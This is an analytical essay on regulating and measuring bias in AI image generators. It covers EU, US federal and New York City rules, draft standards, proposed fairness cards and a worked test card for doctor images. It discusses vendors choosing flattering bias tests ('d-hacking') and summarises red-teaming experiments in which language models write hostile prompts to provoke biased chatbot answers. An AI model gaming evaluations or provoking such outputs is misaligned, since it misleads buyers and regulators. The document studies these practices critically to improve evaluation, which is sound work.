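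The AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

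### Sensitive data and a ban on some images

The same amendment made it easier to look for bias. European data-protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin and health. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, which would include ordinary image generators.

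This use is allowed only when it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. The organisation must also secure the data, keep it from other parties, delete it afterwards and record why it was needed. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data-protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that the practice stay strictly necessary and clearly limited. The article states that it creates no obligation to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk.

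Article 4a may matter less for image generators than for software that scores permit applications, for example. A generated person has no ethnic origin, so labelling the pictures reveals nothing about a real individual. Evaluators could still need sensitive data to measure a classifier's error rates on photographs of real people, or to check whether a generator serves users of different backgrounds equally well. For the first purpose, an authority could reasonably ask why generated faces labelled by annotators wouldn't be enough. Those faces might even be better, because a classifier's error rates on photographs don't always carry over to generated pictures.

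The amendment also includes a ban that directly concerns what image generators produce. Since 2 December 2026, providers may not put a system on the market if it is meant to create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban also covers systems for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The amendment lists safeguards that include data cleaning, refusal training, prompt controls and output filters, so an authority would have to judge the whole deployed system.

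Even this ban has no numerical threshold. Safeguards are adequate if they prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. But everyone agrees that the system should produce none, so legislators could write this rule about outputs without first deciding what mix of people would be correct.

### When the remedy counts as the bias

The US federal government has set conditions on the AI it buys. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025). It requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires accurate responses to requests for factual information or analysis. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements into outputs unless the user prompted those judgements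 or can readily see them.

The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology that, in AI, includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". The first example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in its images, an evident reference to Gemini.

Suppose again that an image model draws women in 10 per cent of its pictures of "a doctor", and that a hidden prompt rewriter raises the share to 50 per cent. The rewriter removes the whole error under a target of equal shares, and cuts it from 30 percentage points to 10 under a workforce target of 40 per cent women. Under the order, however, the rewriter may itself be the bias, because it deliberately changes how often one sex appears. The vendor could fix that by switching the rewriter off, but then 90 per cent of the pictures would show men again.

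*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar division in American discrimination law between its two main doctrines, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment is intentional or direct discrimination, such as rejecting an applicant because of race. Disparate impact is an unjustifiable difference in results caused by a rule that looks neutral. A rewriter that adds "female" to prompts resembles disparate treatment because it uses sex explicitly. A model that draws nearly all doctors as men because of its training data resembles disparate impact. Most bias benchmarks for images measure results, while the order's neutrality principle concerns what developers do intentionally.

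The conflict is narrower than the order's language suggests, and is mainly over neutral prompts about people today. The order also objects to a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of White people while doing so for other groups, but Smith and colleagues include unequal refusal in their list of biases too. Hardly anybody defends pictures of female medieval popes as a remedy for bias.

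Even there, the order is open to interpretation, because it doesn't define "manipulation" and a request for a picture of "a doctor" is not clearly a request for factual information. The neutrality principle permits judgements that users can readily see, so a company might comply by showing the rewritten prompt, which website users often don't see now. A tool like Nizam and Davis's, which lets the user pick the fairness target, seems even more likely to comply.

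US policy has also changed quickly. In December 2024, Zollo and colleagues cited a 2022 White House document that warned about over-sexualised images of women from some racial groups, and a 2023 executive order that told agencies to look for discriminatory outcomes. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. A vendor that had added a prompt rewriter to diversify its images and satisfy the government might have to justify it after a change of administration.

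### What agencies may request from vendors

The order left the details to the budget office. Its director issued them on 11 December as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies buying a language model must request an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; materials for users; and a way for users to report bad outputs.

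An agency can request further information, including the results and methods of the vendor's own bias evaluations. The memorandum's example is a test that uses pairs of prompts on political topics. Agencies can also request the system prompts and the kinds of output that filters restrict. For an image generator, this information could reveal a hidden rule like the one ChatGPT once had about ancestries.

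The order defines a large language model as one that produces natural-language responses, so it doesn't directly cover a model that only makes images. For tools that generate images or voices, agencies must use the guidance "where practicable" to decide what documentation to demand. If a chatbot has an image tool, its chat model, which may rewrite the prompts, counts as a language model under the order, but the image model does not.

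The memorandum contains no bias measure or pass mark. An agency could meet the minimum requirement by collecting OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 or Google DeepMind's for Gemini 3 Pro Image, neither of which includes results on how the models depict different groups. If the agency requested the vendors' own evaluations, it might get a gender count from one and a set of political prompt pairs from the other.

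A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can still lose its contract, because agencies must make the relevant requirements material to the contract. Under the order, the vendor would then pay to decommission the model. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* compared the guidance to how the government would treat high-risk contracts.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, doubts that M-26-04 will change much. Vendors evaluate themselves, and the memorandum sets no minimum level of detail for the cards. Users' complaints mostly go to the vendor, who decides what to do about them. An earlier memorandum requires independent evaluation of AI that agencies buy, but M-26-04 doesn't mention it. Agencies have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most large developers already had contracts.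 Hickok's organisation has lobbied for stricter procurement rules for years, but anyone can check these points against the text.

### A rule with a formula

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation the audit must use.

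The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, as under the four-fifths rule. If the tool scores people rather than selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the sample median instead of the selection rate. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Black women, and reports how many people had no known category.

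The calculation normally uses records of real applicants. An employer may rely on artificial test data only if there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, and must explain how the data was produced. Auditors must not have helped develop or distribute the tool, and must have no financial interest in the vendor or the employer. M-26-04 has no comparable requirements for the bias evaluations that vendors hand over.

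Combining sex with race can reveal disparities that the overall rates for men and women don't show. In the rule's first worked example, a tool selects 48 per cent of men and 47 per cent of women, for a ratio of 0.979. But it selects only 7 of the 17 Native American women, and their ratio of 0.789 is the only one in the example below four-fifths. The group makes up less than 1 per cent of the sample, and auditors may leave groups under 2 per cent out of the ratios if they justify this and publish those groups' numbers. Auditors have some reason to leave out such small groups, since selecting one more of the 17 women would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

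The second example is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Three of 12 Asian women (25 per cent) scored above the median, compared with 75 per cent in the groups with the highest rate, so their impact ratio was 0.33. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer who published the 0.33 and notified the candidates could keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

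New York's rule specifies the measure and implies a target of equal rates, but it sets no threshold. It also wouldn't cover an image generator, which doesn't score or rank anyone.

| Rule | Measure | Target | Threshold | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | None | None | None | Model |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | None | No bias likely to harm safety or rights or cause illegal discrimination | None | System, mainly its data sets |
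| Executive Order 14319 and M-26-04 | None; vendors report their own tests | Truth-seeking and neutrality | None | Model, system or application, as appropriate |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Impact ratio | Equal rates, by implication | None | Hiring tool, normally with data from real use |

### Choosing a flattering test

A vendor allowed to choose its own bias test can pick one it passes. Zollo and colleagues use the term "d-hacking" (discrimination hacking) for arriving at a test that makes a system look fair when it isn't. A team may do this without noticing if it tries several reasonable tests and reports the one with the clearest result.

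A vendor can raise its chance of passing a bias test by repeating the test and reporting only the best result. A generator that draws women 40 per cent of the time has about an 18 per cent chance of passing a four-fifths test with 100 pictures of one job. If the vendor makes five such batches and reports the best one, the chance rises to 63 per cent. With ten batches, it is 86 per cent. Even if the vendor truthfully described the prompt, the labels and the formula, the agency could not detect this selection without knowing how many batches the vendor had made.

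Zollo and colleagues ran four experiments on how a reasonable-looking test can mislead. In one, they asked the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 for pictures of a White, an Asian, a Latina and a Black woman, and varied the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture. Software then scored each picture for sexual content.

At a guidance scale of 3, images of the four groups had similar sexualisation scores. As the setting rose, the scores for Latina women climbed rapidly while the others hardly changed, and from 7 upwards the gap was very large. A vendor that tested only at 3 could report equal treatment, while a user who raised the setting to 7 would get very unequal results. The scoring software may have its own biases about who looks sexualised, but it was the same at every setting, so those biases can't easily explain why the gap grew.

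Two other experiments were about red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, often with a language model writing the attacks. M-26-04 lists a vendor's use of red teaming among the further information agencies may request. In the first experiment, each of seven language models wrote 1,000 hostile question templates, and Zollo and colleagues put the questions about women to four chatbots. Across the seven attackers, Llama3-8B seemed the most easily provoked into toxic answers. But a developer who used only Mistral-7B as the attacker, perhaps for innocent reasons, would have found Llama3-8B the least biased of the four.

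The second tested whether results from single questions carry over to conversations. It placed zero, one, three or five exchanges about school mathematics or health before each attack, this time on gay people. Gemma-2-2B looked worse than the larger Gemma-2-9B when the attack came alone, but better when it came mid-conversation. The pattern also varied with the attacker and the subject. The experiment tested only text, but many people now request pictures within a chat, so the same problem could affect image products.

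These results show that an agency with a favourable report from each of two vendors can't conclude much about which product is less biased unless it knows that both vendors used the same settings and attacks. No rule requires vendors to use the same ones. None of these results proves that a vendor has cheated.

### Passing a test and obeying the law

The remaining experiment concerns the gap between a fairness test and illegal discrimination. Zollo and colleagues had GPT-4o write 250 résumés without names for a social worker job. They made four copies of each, differing only in a name and email address typical of White, Black, Asian or Hispanic applicants. Five small language models then summarised the résumés for a hiring manager.

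The obvious fairness test is whether the summaries are equally good for each group. Zollo and colleagues measured this with ROUGE, a common score based on how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Each of the five models had scores within 0.02 of each other across the groups, and Llama-2-7B had the highest average. A company that relied on this test would have chosen Llama-2-7B and reported that it treated all groups alike.

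Another language model then acted as the hiring manager and decided whom to interview. With Llama-2-7B's summaries, it chose White applicants at a rate about 5 per cent higher than Black or Hispanic ones, although the résumés were the same. With Gemma-2's summaries, the largest gap was under 2 per cent. Its decisions were much less biased when Llama-2-7B summarised résumés without names and the researchers added the names afterwards, so the summaries were the main source of the bias.

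In one example, the model Qwen-2 wrote summaries for "Diego Hernandez" and "John Harris". Hernandez's was better by ROUGE score, at 0.42 to Harris's 0.33, but Harris got the interview. His summary was longer and more positive, and it scored 1 on the researchers' keyword check for emotional intelligence, while Hernandez's scored 0.

Simple comparisons of tone, length and keywords would have pointed to Gemma-2-2B as the fairer choice. Under the disparate impact doctrine, an employer may be able to justify a disparity by a business need, but it has to stop using a tool if a less discriminatory one would meet the same need. By relying on ROUGE, the company could have claimed that no such alternative existed, even though one of its five candidates was one.

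The experiment is a simulation, as Zollo and colleagues stress, and a language model may not decide as a human manager would. The experiment also doesn't establish that the disparity would be illegal. The four-fifths rule would not flag the 5 per cent gap if it meant interview rates of 50 and 45 per cent, an impact ratio of 0.90, but would flag it if it meant rates of 20 and 15 per cent, a ratio of 0.75.

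New York's law, the most precise of the four rules, probably wouldn't cover this tool either, even if the tool influenced who got an interview. The law applies to software that outputs a score, tag, classification, recommendation or ranking, and a written summary doesn't seem to be any of these.

A bias score is harder to connect to illegal discrimination when the system makes pictures. The disparate impact doctrine applies to decisions about jobs, loans and housing, and a generator that draws only male surgeons makes no such decision. A count of the men and women in generated pictures could become relevant evidence if, for instance, an employer used the pictures in recruitment and they discouraged women from applying. Even then, a court would want to know about the applicants, and it could learn very little about them from a benchmark score of 0.2.

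### The case for leaving the measure open

Legislators may have good reasons not to prescribe a specific measure. Executive Order 14319 directed the budget office to "avoid over-prescription" and leave vendors room for different approaches. This is partly meant to spare companies trouble, but there is a better argument for it.

A test written into law may stay there long after researchers have found its faults. FID has stayed in use for years despite serious criticism, even though no law has required it. If a regulator had adopted CLIP's labels and a four-fifths ratio for neutral prompts in 2023, it would now be enforcing a test that relies on a poor race classifier and misses the male skew SDXL shows only for "a successful person".

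Developers can also train for a published test, as Onoda and colleagues did with CLIP's labels, and gain points that don't show up when other labellers are used. An open-ended duty to deal with bias sets no single target score, and a regulator can use a test the developer has never seen.

Image generators also have different uses, and Luna and colleagues recommend different tests for police pictures and for classroom pictures. They propose a standard card on which auditors record what they tested, why they chose the measure and which harms they had in mind. The card would let others criticize an auditor's choice of test without requiring every auditor to use the same one. Discrimination law has relied for decades on words like "unjustified", which courts interpret case by case, and its four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb.

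Zollo and colleagues want more specific rules, but they argue that better methods have to come first, because regulators can't require a reliable test that doesn't exist yet.

These arguments are strong reasons not to write one benchmark into a statute, but they are weaker as a defence of the present rules. An open-ended duty is hard to game when a regulator or an independent auditor picks the test. Under M-26-04 the vendor picks it, so the lack of a fixed measure makes gaming easier. Courts can interpret vague words because they hear evidence from both sides, whereas an agency reading a vendor's evaluation usually hears only from the vendor.

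Flexibility also requires someone who can judge each case. The AI Office could perhaps build the expertise to assess every provider's own method, but a town council that needs pictures for a leaflet could not. The council would be better off with a mediocre test that every vendor has to take than with two excellent tests that it can't compare.

New York's approach is one possible compromise. It specifies the formula and the groups and requires an independent auditor, but it doesn't say what result is acceptable, so it allows comparison but not enforcement. Because tests can go out of date, a required bias test could also have an expiry date, like M-26-04, which lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

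## What a standard for fairness evaluation would have to fix

A standard for bias tests could define terms, specify what evaluators must disclose, prescribe how they run the test, or set a passing score. Each of these is harder to agree on than the one before. Two people who disagree about how many female engineers a generator should draw can still agree on what "bias" means and on publishing their prompts, but they probably can't agree on a passing score.

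Committees of experts write technical standards, and companies usually follow them voluntarily. For AI, the main international ones come from ISO and IEC, two standards organisations with a joint committee on the subject, and from IEEE, an engineering association. CEN and CENELEC write the European ones through their own joint committee, JTC 21. Some of these will become harmonised standards. Once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the law it covers.

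### Vocabulary

Smith and colleagues found that researchers sometimes confuse bias with fairness. A shared vocabulary would distinguish the two. It would also need separate terms for the model and the served system, and for a figure's apparent gender and a real person's stated gender.

An international committee can do this work, because a definition doesn't commit anyone to a particular mix of people. Several documents already exist, including ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 technical report that catalogues types and sources of bias and surveys ways to measure them. The European version, CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023*, covers every stage from data collection to use and focuses on decisions people make with the help of AI.

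ISO/IEC TS 12791 describes techniques for treating unwanted bias, but only in classification and regression, according to DIN's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2023). Classification sorts things into categories, and regression predicts a number, such as a credit score. An image generator does neither, although the model that labels its pictures is a classifier. CEN and CENELEC published their version in November 2024 as a technical specification, which ranks below a full standard. Davis and Schmidt argue in *Standardised bias?* (2025) that the specification avoids the contested question of what bias is.

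IEEE 7003, from 2024, is mostly about process. Luna and colleagues say it encourages bias impact assessments, consultation with stakeholders and continuous auditing. A company could do all of this and still choose its own measure of bias. Newer international projects don't fill this gap for images either. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) lists one on evaluating large language models and another on bias in AI used by healthcare organisations.

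### The European draft on bias

The European draft prEN 18283 is the closest thing to a bias standard with legal weight. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from Germany's standards body, the draft covers concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias in AI systems. This includes bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias from algorithmic factors such as design choices. A skewed reference set seems to fall within that scope, since evaluators use it to assess a generator.

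The project began in November 2024. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says the two organisations adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to have the main AI Act standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. ETUC reported in February 2026 that experts had reviewed the bias draft at a three-day workshop in Delft and aimed to send it to the European Commission by 15 June. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that the Commission checks every draft it has requested before the public enquiry. In an enquiry, national standards bodies collect comments and vote.

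DIN now lists a draft of prEN 18283 dated November 2026, so it has probably reached the enquiry stage. The standard is still unfinished, and following it doesn't yet give a company any presumption of compliance.

A related draft on quality management drew 1,288 comments and failed to win enough votes in an enquiry that closed in January 2026. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité nevertheless lists it as a published standard with a 2026 date. At that pace, the bias standard would be ready before the AI Act's high-risk rules start in December 2027.

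The most important phrase in the draft's published scope may be "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. Suppose a generator draws men in 90 per cent of its pictures of doctors. If the provider has specified nothing about gender, or has specified that the pictures should follow the training data, it could argue that the skew is not unwanted. The phrase leaves out bias that is unwanted only by the people in the pictures or the people who see them.

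Such wording is sensible for some uses. A clothing company might want a generator that draws only women for its dress catalogue, and it would have no use for a standard that classified this as a defect. The scope "includes" unwanted bias, so it may also cover other bias, and the AI Act's duty on harmful and discriminatory bias applies to high-risk systems whatever the provider wants.

It is less clear what happens when the provider and the deployer disagree, for example when a council deploying the generator objects to the skew and the provider doesn't. DIN's summary joins the two parties with "and", while ETUC's uses "or". Under ETUC's wording, the council's objection would be enough for the bias to count as unwanted.

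### Disclosure

Evaluators who disagree about what counts as a fair result could still agree to report how they got their results. Conferences could require this of authors, and procurement offices of vendors, without waiting for a standards body. Model cards already exist, but the current ones from OpenAI and Google contain no results on how demographic groups appear in generated images.

Vladimirova and colleagues propose a Fairness Card with eight mandatory fields:

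- the model or product, its version, and how the product differs from the underlying model
- the intended uses, and those the evaluation doesn't cover
- the harms in question, and whose perspective defines them
- the attributes tested, how evaluators label them, and at least some combinations, such as gender with race
- the test protocol, including prompts, paraphrases, seeds, settings, sample sizes and refusals
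- the metrics and decision rules, with a reason for any threshold
- the steps taken to reduce bias, and their side effects
- the plan for monitoring the system after release

For images, evaluators would also release the labelling rules and a small grid of pictures. A research paper could use a shorter card, while a company's card would have to cover the deployed system. The requirement would apply only when somebody offers a fairness result as evidence of improvement, so exploratory research would be exempt. A company that can't release its data would still have to describe the test and say what it withheld.

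The researchers filled in a card for their own audit of a language model. The model fails because it exceeds the 5 per cent limit on three of the four prompt families. Another evaluator could still test only the fourth family and report a pass, but the card would show readers that the other three were missing.

The same paper includes a small image test that shows why a card would help. The researchers made 16 pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion, looked through them, and reported that over 85 per cent of the pictures for high-status jobs showed men who appeared white. The result is plausible, but nobody could repeat the test exactly, because the description doesn't give the model's version or a rule for labelling the people, and it refers to "both models" after naming only one.

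Luna and colleagues propose a standard card, called a THUMB card, with five parts: the context, a scenario in which gender bias could appear, an example, the harms to look for, and an audit strategy. They filled in three cards to match risk tiers in the AI Act.

| Use | Risk tier | What could go wrong | Recommended tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police sketches of suspects | High | "A person" who committed a robbery is a man by default | Gender counts, embedding comparisons and effects on later tasks, repeated with other seeds and wordings |
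| Media and public health | Limited | A request for a female doctor is less likely to produce a doctor than one for a male doctor | Gender counts first, then stereotyped associations and sexualised content |
| Classroom and creative pictures | Minimal | "A doctor" or "a nurse" is nearly always the same gender | Gender counts, with other tests where there is a specific concern |

Developers have already tried using image generators for police sketches. Luna and colleagues cite Forensic Sketch AIrtist, a 2022 hackathon project that drew suspects from descriptions and alarmed experts.

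Doctors appear in both of the lower tiers, and a vaccination campaign would get a more thorough test than a school worksheet even if both used the same generator. This seems right for a buyer with one purpose. A vendor that sells to everybody can't know which card applies, so it would have to prepare for the strictest use it permits.

The two proposals complement each other, since a Fairness Card records how evaluators ran a test and a THUMB card records why they chose it. But the three THUMB cards set no thresholds and cover only gender, and Luna and colleagues have not yet tested them with auditors.

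### A shared test protocol

Disclosure lets a buyer see that two vendors ran different tests. To compare the vendors, the buyer needs both to run the same test on the same layer of the product, with the same prompts, number of pictures, settings, labeller and treatment of refusals.

Small details of a test can change its result. In another experiment, Vladimirova and colleagues told a language model from Mistral that one of two people, Philippe and Elena, was a top manager and the other an assistant, and asked it to guess which was which. One version added that Elena liked birdwatching and Philippe did not like travelling. With little randomness in the model's word choice, it picked Elena as the manager in 50 per cent of answers and Philippe in 26 per cent. With more randomness, it picked Elena in 26 per cent and Philippe in 28 per cent.

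Each figure comes from only 50 answers, so the change could be due to chance. The model also gave contradictory reasons, describing birdwatching in one answer as a hobby for people who stay at home and in another as one that requires a lot of travel. A protocol that let evaluators use a single wording and setting could therefore produce almost any verdict. The protocol should either specify several wordings and settings or require evaluators to report how much the result varies across them.

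A standards committee, a public testing laboratory or a group of large buyers could write such a protocol. Academic benchmarks such as HEIM, INFELM and HoloFair already have detailed protocols, but nobody has the authority to make vendors use the same one. Committees do standardise tests of AI accuracy. ETUC lists a document on evaluating how accurately systems process language, and Portail Qualité lists a draft on computer vision.

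Biometrics has gone further, with ISO/IEC 19795-10 covering how to measure differences in a biometric system's performance between demographic groups. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 men and 1,000 women through an airport gate that compares each face with a passport photograph. The tester knows that everyone is carrying their own passport, so every rejection is a mistake. If the gate turns away 10 men and 30 women, its error rate is 1 per cent for men and 3 per cent for women. The tester can calculate these rates without deciding how many of the travellers should be women.

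Everybody agrees that a gate that checks travellers' identities should ideally make no errors, though its operator still has to decide how large a difference in error rates between groups is acceptable, and whether it is worse to reject a genuine traveller or admit an impostor. For the prompt "a photo of a doctor", a picture of a man and a picture of a woman are both correct, so evaluators can't count errors in the same way.

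People can agree on what "a photo of a female doctor" should show. If 1,000 such requests produce 970 women, and 1,000 requests for a male doctor produce 995 men, the generator fails 3 per cent of the time for women and 0.5 per cent for men, although the gender labels still depend on appearance. People can also agree that a generator should refuse equally harmless requests at the same rate. A standards committee could start with these tests, but they wouldn't detect a skew in the response to neutral prompts such as "a photo of a doctor".

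### A pass mark

Setting a pass mark for neutral prompts requires choosing a target, a disparity statistic and the largest acceptable deviation. A buyer can make these choices for its own purchases, but for a whole market they seem to belong to a legislature or a regulator that answers to one, because they affect people who had no part in the purchase.

Existing thresholds are either borrowed, like the four-fifths rule, or left to the provider. A draft European standard on AI risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*. If providers can also define which bias is unwanted, they may end up setting both the target and the threshold, though an authority could still challenge their choices.

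Smith and colleagues say that any claim of fairness needs a threshold that is fixed in advance and allows for chance variation and labelling errors. They found such a threshold missing even from research on equal performance, where the target is least controversial. Most of these studies imply that the gap between groups should be zero but don't state how far from zero it can be, and no finite test can prove that a gap is exactly zero.

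Smith and colleagues would also test bias-reduction methods for image quality, prompt matching, performance on unfamiliar subjects and harmful side effects. A developer who reported a narrower gender gap would then also have to report anything that got worse as a result.

### A card for "a photo of a doctor"

Suppose a council wants pictures of doctors for a careers leaflet and tests one image generator. The card below is invented, but a real one could look similar.

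| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Careers leaflet for school leavers |
| Layer tested | The public website in standard mode, including prompt rewriting and filters, on 1 December 2026 |
| Prompts | "A photo of a doctor", "a photo of a doctor at work" and "a photo of a successful doctor", chosen before the test |
| Sample size | 1,000 requests per prompt, one picture each |
| Seeds | The website doesn't let users set them, so every request starts a new session and the council keeps every picture |
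| Refusals | Counted for each prompt, with no second attempts; more than 2 per cent is a fail |
| Labeller | A face classifier that answers "woman", "man" or "unclear" |
| Labeller's error | Recognises 97 per cent of women and 98 per cent of men, checked by hand on 200 of each from this product |
| Statistic | Women's share of the clear pictures, corrected for the labeller's error, with a 95 per cent interval |
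| Target | 50 per cent women, because the leaflet should invite everyone to apply |
| Threshold | 40 to 60 per cent, for every prompt |
| Verdict | Pass if the whole interval is within the threshold, fail if all of it is outside, otherwise undecided |

The "undecided" verdict means that an uncertain result doesn't have to count as a pass or a fail. Generating the 3,000 pictures would take an hour and 40 minutes at the speed Lee and colleagues measured for Stable Diffusion. The hand checks would probably take longer.

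Here are some possible results. The last column shows the verdicts if the council had instead chosen a workforce target of 40 per cent women, with the same 10-point margin.

| Prompt | Refused | Unclear | Labelled as women | Corrected share (%) | 95% interval (%) | Target 50% | Target 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a doctor" | 6 | 14 | 455 of 980 | 46.8 | 43.1 to 50.4 | Pass | Undecided |
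| "A photo of a doctor at work" | 8 | 32 | 394 of 960 | 41.1 | 37.5 to 44.7 | Undecided | Pass |
| "A photo of a successful doctor" | 5 | 15 | 245 of 980 | 24.2 | 20.9 to 27.5 | Fail | Fail |

The product fails because the third prompt fails under either target. A vendor that tested only "a photo of a doctor" could have reported a pass against the 50 per cent target. Changing the target swaps the verdicts on the first two prompts, although the pictures, labels and formula stay the same.

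To establish whether the share in the second row is above the lower limit of 40 per cent, the council would have to check more labels by hand as well as generate more pictures. The measured share is only 1.1 points above the limit, and uncertainty about the labeller's error rates adds a margin of about 1.6 points in either direction, however many pictures the council generates.

This card covers only gender. A test of gender combined with five bands of skin tone would have ten groups, so an equal share would be 10 per cent. With 1,000 pictures, chance would leave each share uncertain by about 2 percentage points, a fifth of its value. The council would need a larger sample or a looser threshold. It would also need a separate test of whether the male and female doctors wear different clothes or are shown doing different things.

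### Objections to standardising

A company could fill in every field of a card, cite it in its advertising and change nothing. Vladimirova and colleagues call this "compliance theater" and reply that a card exposes an evaluator's choices so that others can dispute them. This works only if those people can act on what they read. New York's hiring rule, for example, allows an employer to publish a very poor ratio and keep using the tool. A card would be harder to treat as a formality if vendors also had to give the pictures and labels to an independent tester, who could repeat part of the audit.

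Others would rather spend the effort on better training data or stricter rules for developers, since a card doesn't change what a generator draws. But without a common test, nobody can tell whether the new data reduced a bias or the developer merely measured it differently. Vladimirova and colleagues say a special reporting standard would be less urgent if large studies found that verdicts stay the same across wordings, settings and labellers, and that refusals affect different groups equally.

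The worry that a standard would make fairness results look more objective than they are is harder to answer. "46.8 per cent, pass" looks like a measurement of fairness, but the "pass" depends on a target that the council chose. A standard could require evaluators to print the target beside the result and give the verdict under at least one alternative target, as in the table above. This would show readers the choice of target but not the choices behind the labels. A reader who sees only "woman" and "man" may not notice that the test has no category for anyone else.

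Developers will optimise for any test that matters, and Smith and colleagues point out that a generator can reach an even split between groups and still serve one of them badly. To make the test harder to optimise for, a standard could publish the types of prompt but keep the exact wording secret until after the test.

Keeping prompts secret, though, conflicts with Vladimirova and colleagues' proposal that evaluators publish every prompt and keep the prompt families fixed from one version to the next. As a compromise, evaluators could use a fixed public set to track changes over time and a fresh secret set for verdicts, then publish the secret prompts afterwards. The tester would need to keep the secret prompts out of the vendor's logs, which is difficult when the product runs on the vendor's servers.

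An international standard could also impose one culture's norms on others. The four-fifths rule is American, and so are many of the racial categories in common use. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that if fairness depends on context, people need comparable evidence about how a system behaves in different contexts. This is a good argument for a standard that requires a target and lets each country or buyer choose it, but not for a single worldwide pass mark. Even a list of mandatory attributes involves a choice, since one that included gender and skin tone but left out caste would miss a division that matters a great deal in India.

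The most serious objection is that technical committees would settle questions of rights. Davis and Schmidt argue that the AI Act in effect outsources difficult questions about bias to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. These committees arguably lack the legitimacy to answer such questions themselves, and if they instead seek consensus among people with opposing interests, they may never find it. The result could be a standard too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the variety of systems it covers.

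JTC 21 is a small group for such a task. When it surveyed its members and observers in 2025, 195 people were eligible to answer. Its working drafts are confidential. In September 2025, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures that the process is transparent, inclusive and accountable. A civil society organisation had complained about how little the standards bodies have to disclose, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025). In a later letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she acknowledged that the Commission had clarified several aspects of its oversight.

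According to Davis and Schmidt, a draft Commission decision from January 2025 told CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection. But the EESC, the EU's advisory body for employers, workers and civil society, insists in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards should remain technical tools and not regulate workers' rights.

A similar division for image generators would leave vocabulary, disclosure and the test protocol to the committees, and the target and threshold to public authorities or, for their own purchases, to buyers. This seems the best division available, but these decisions overlap. A committee that chooses to discard refused requests, or to use only two gender labels, also decides whose complaints the test can check. The people affected therefore need a say in the protocol as well as the threshold.
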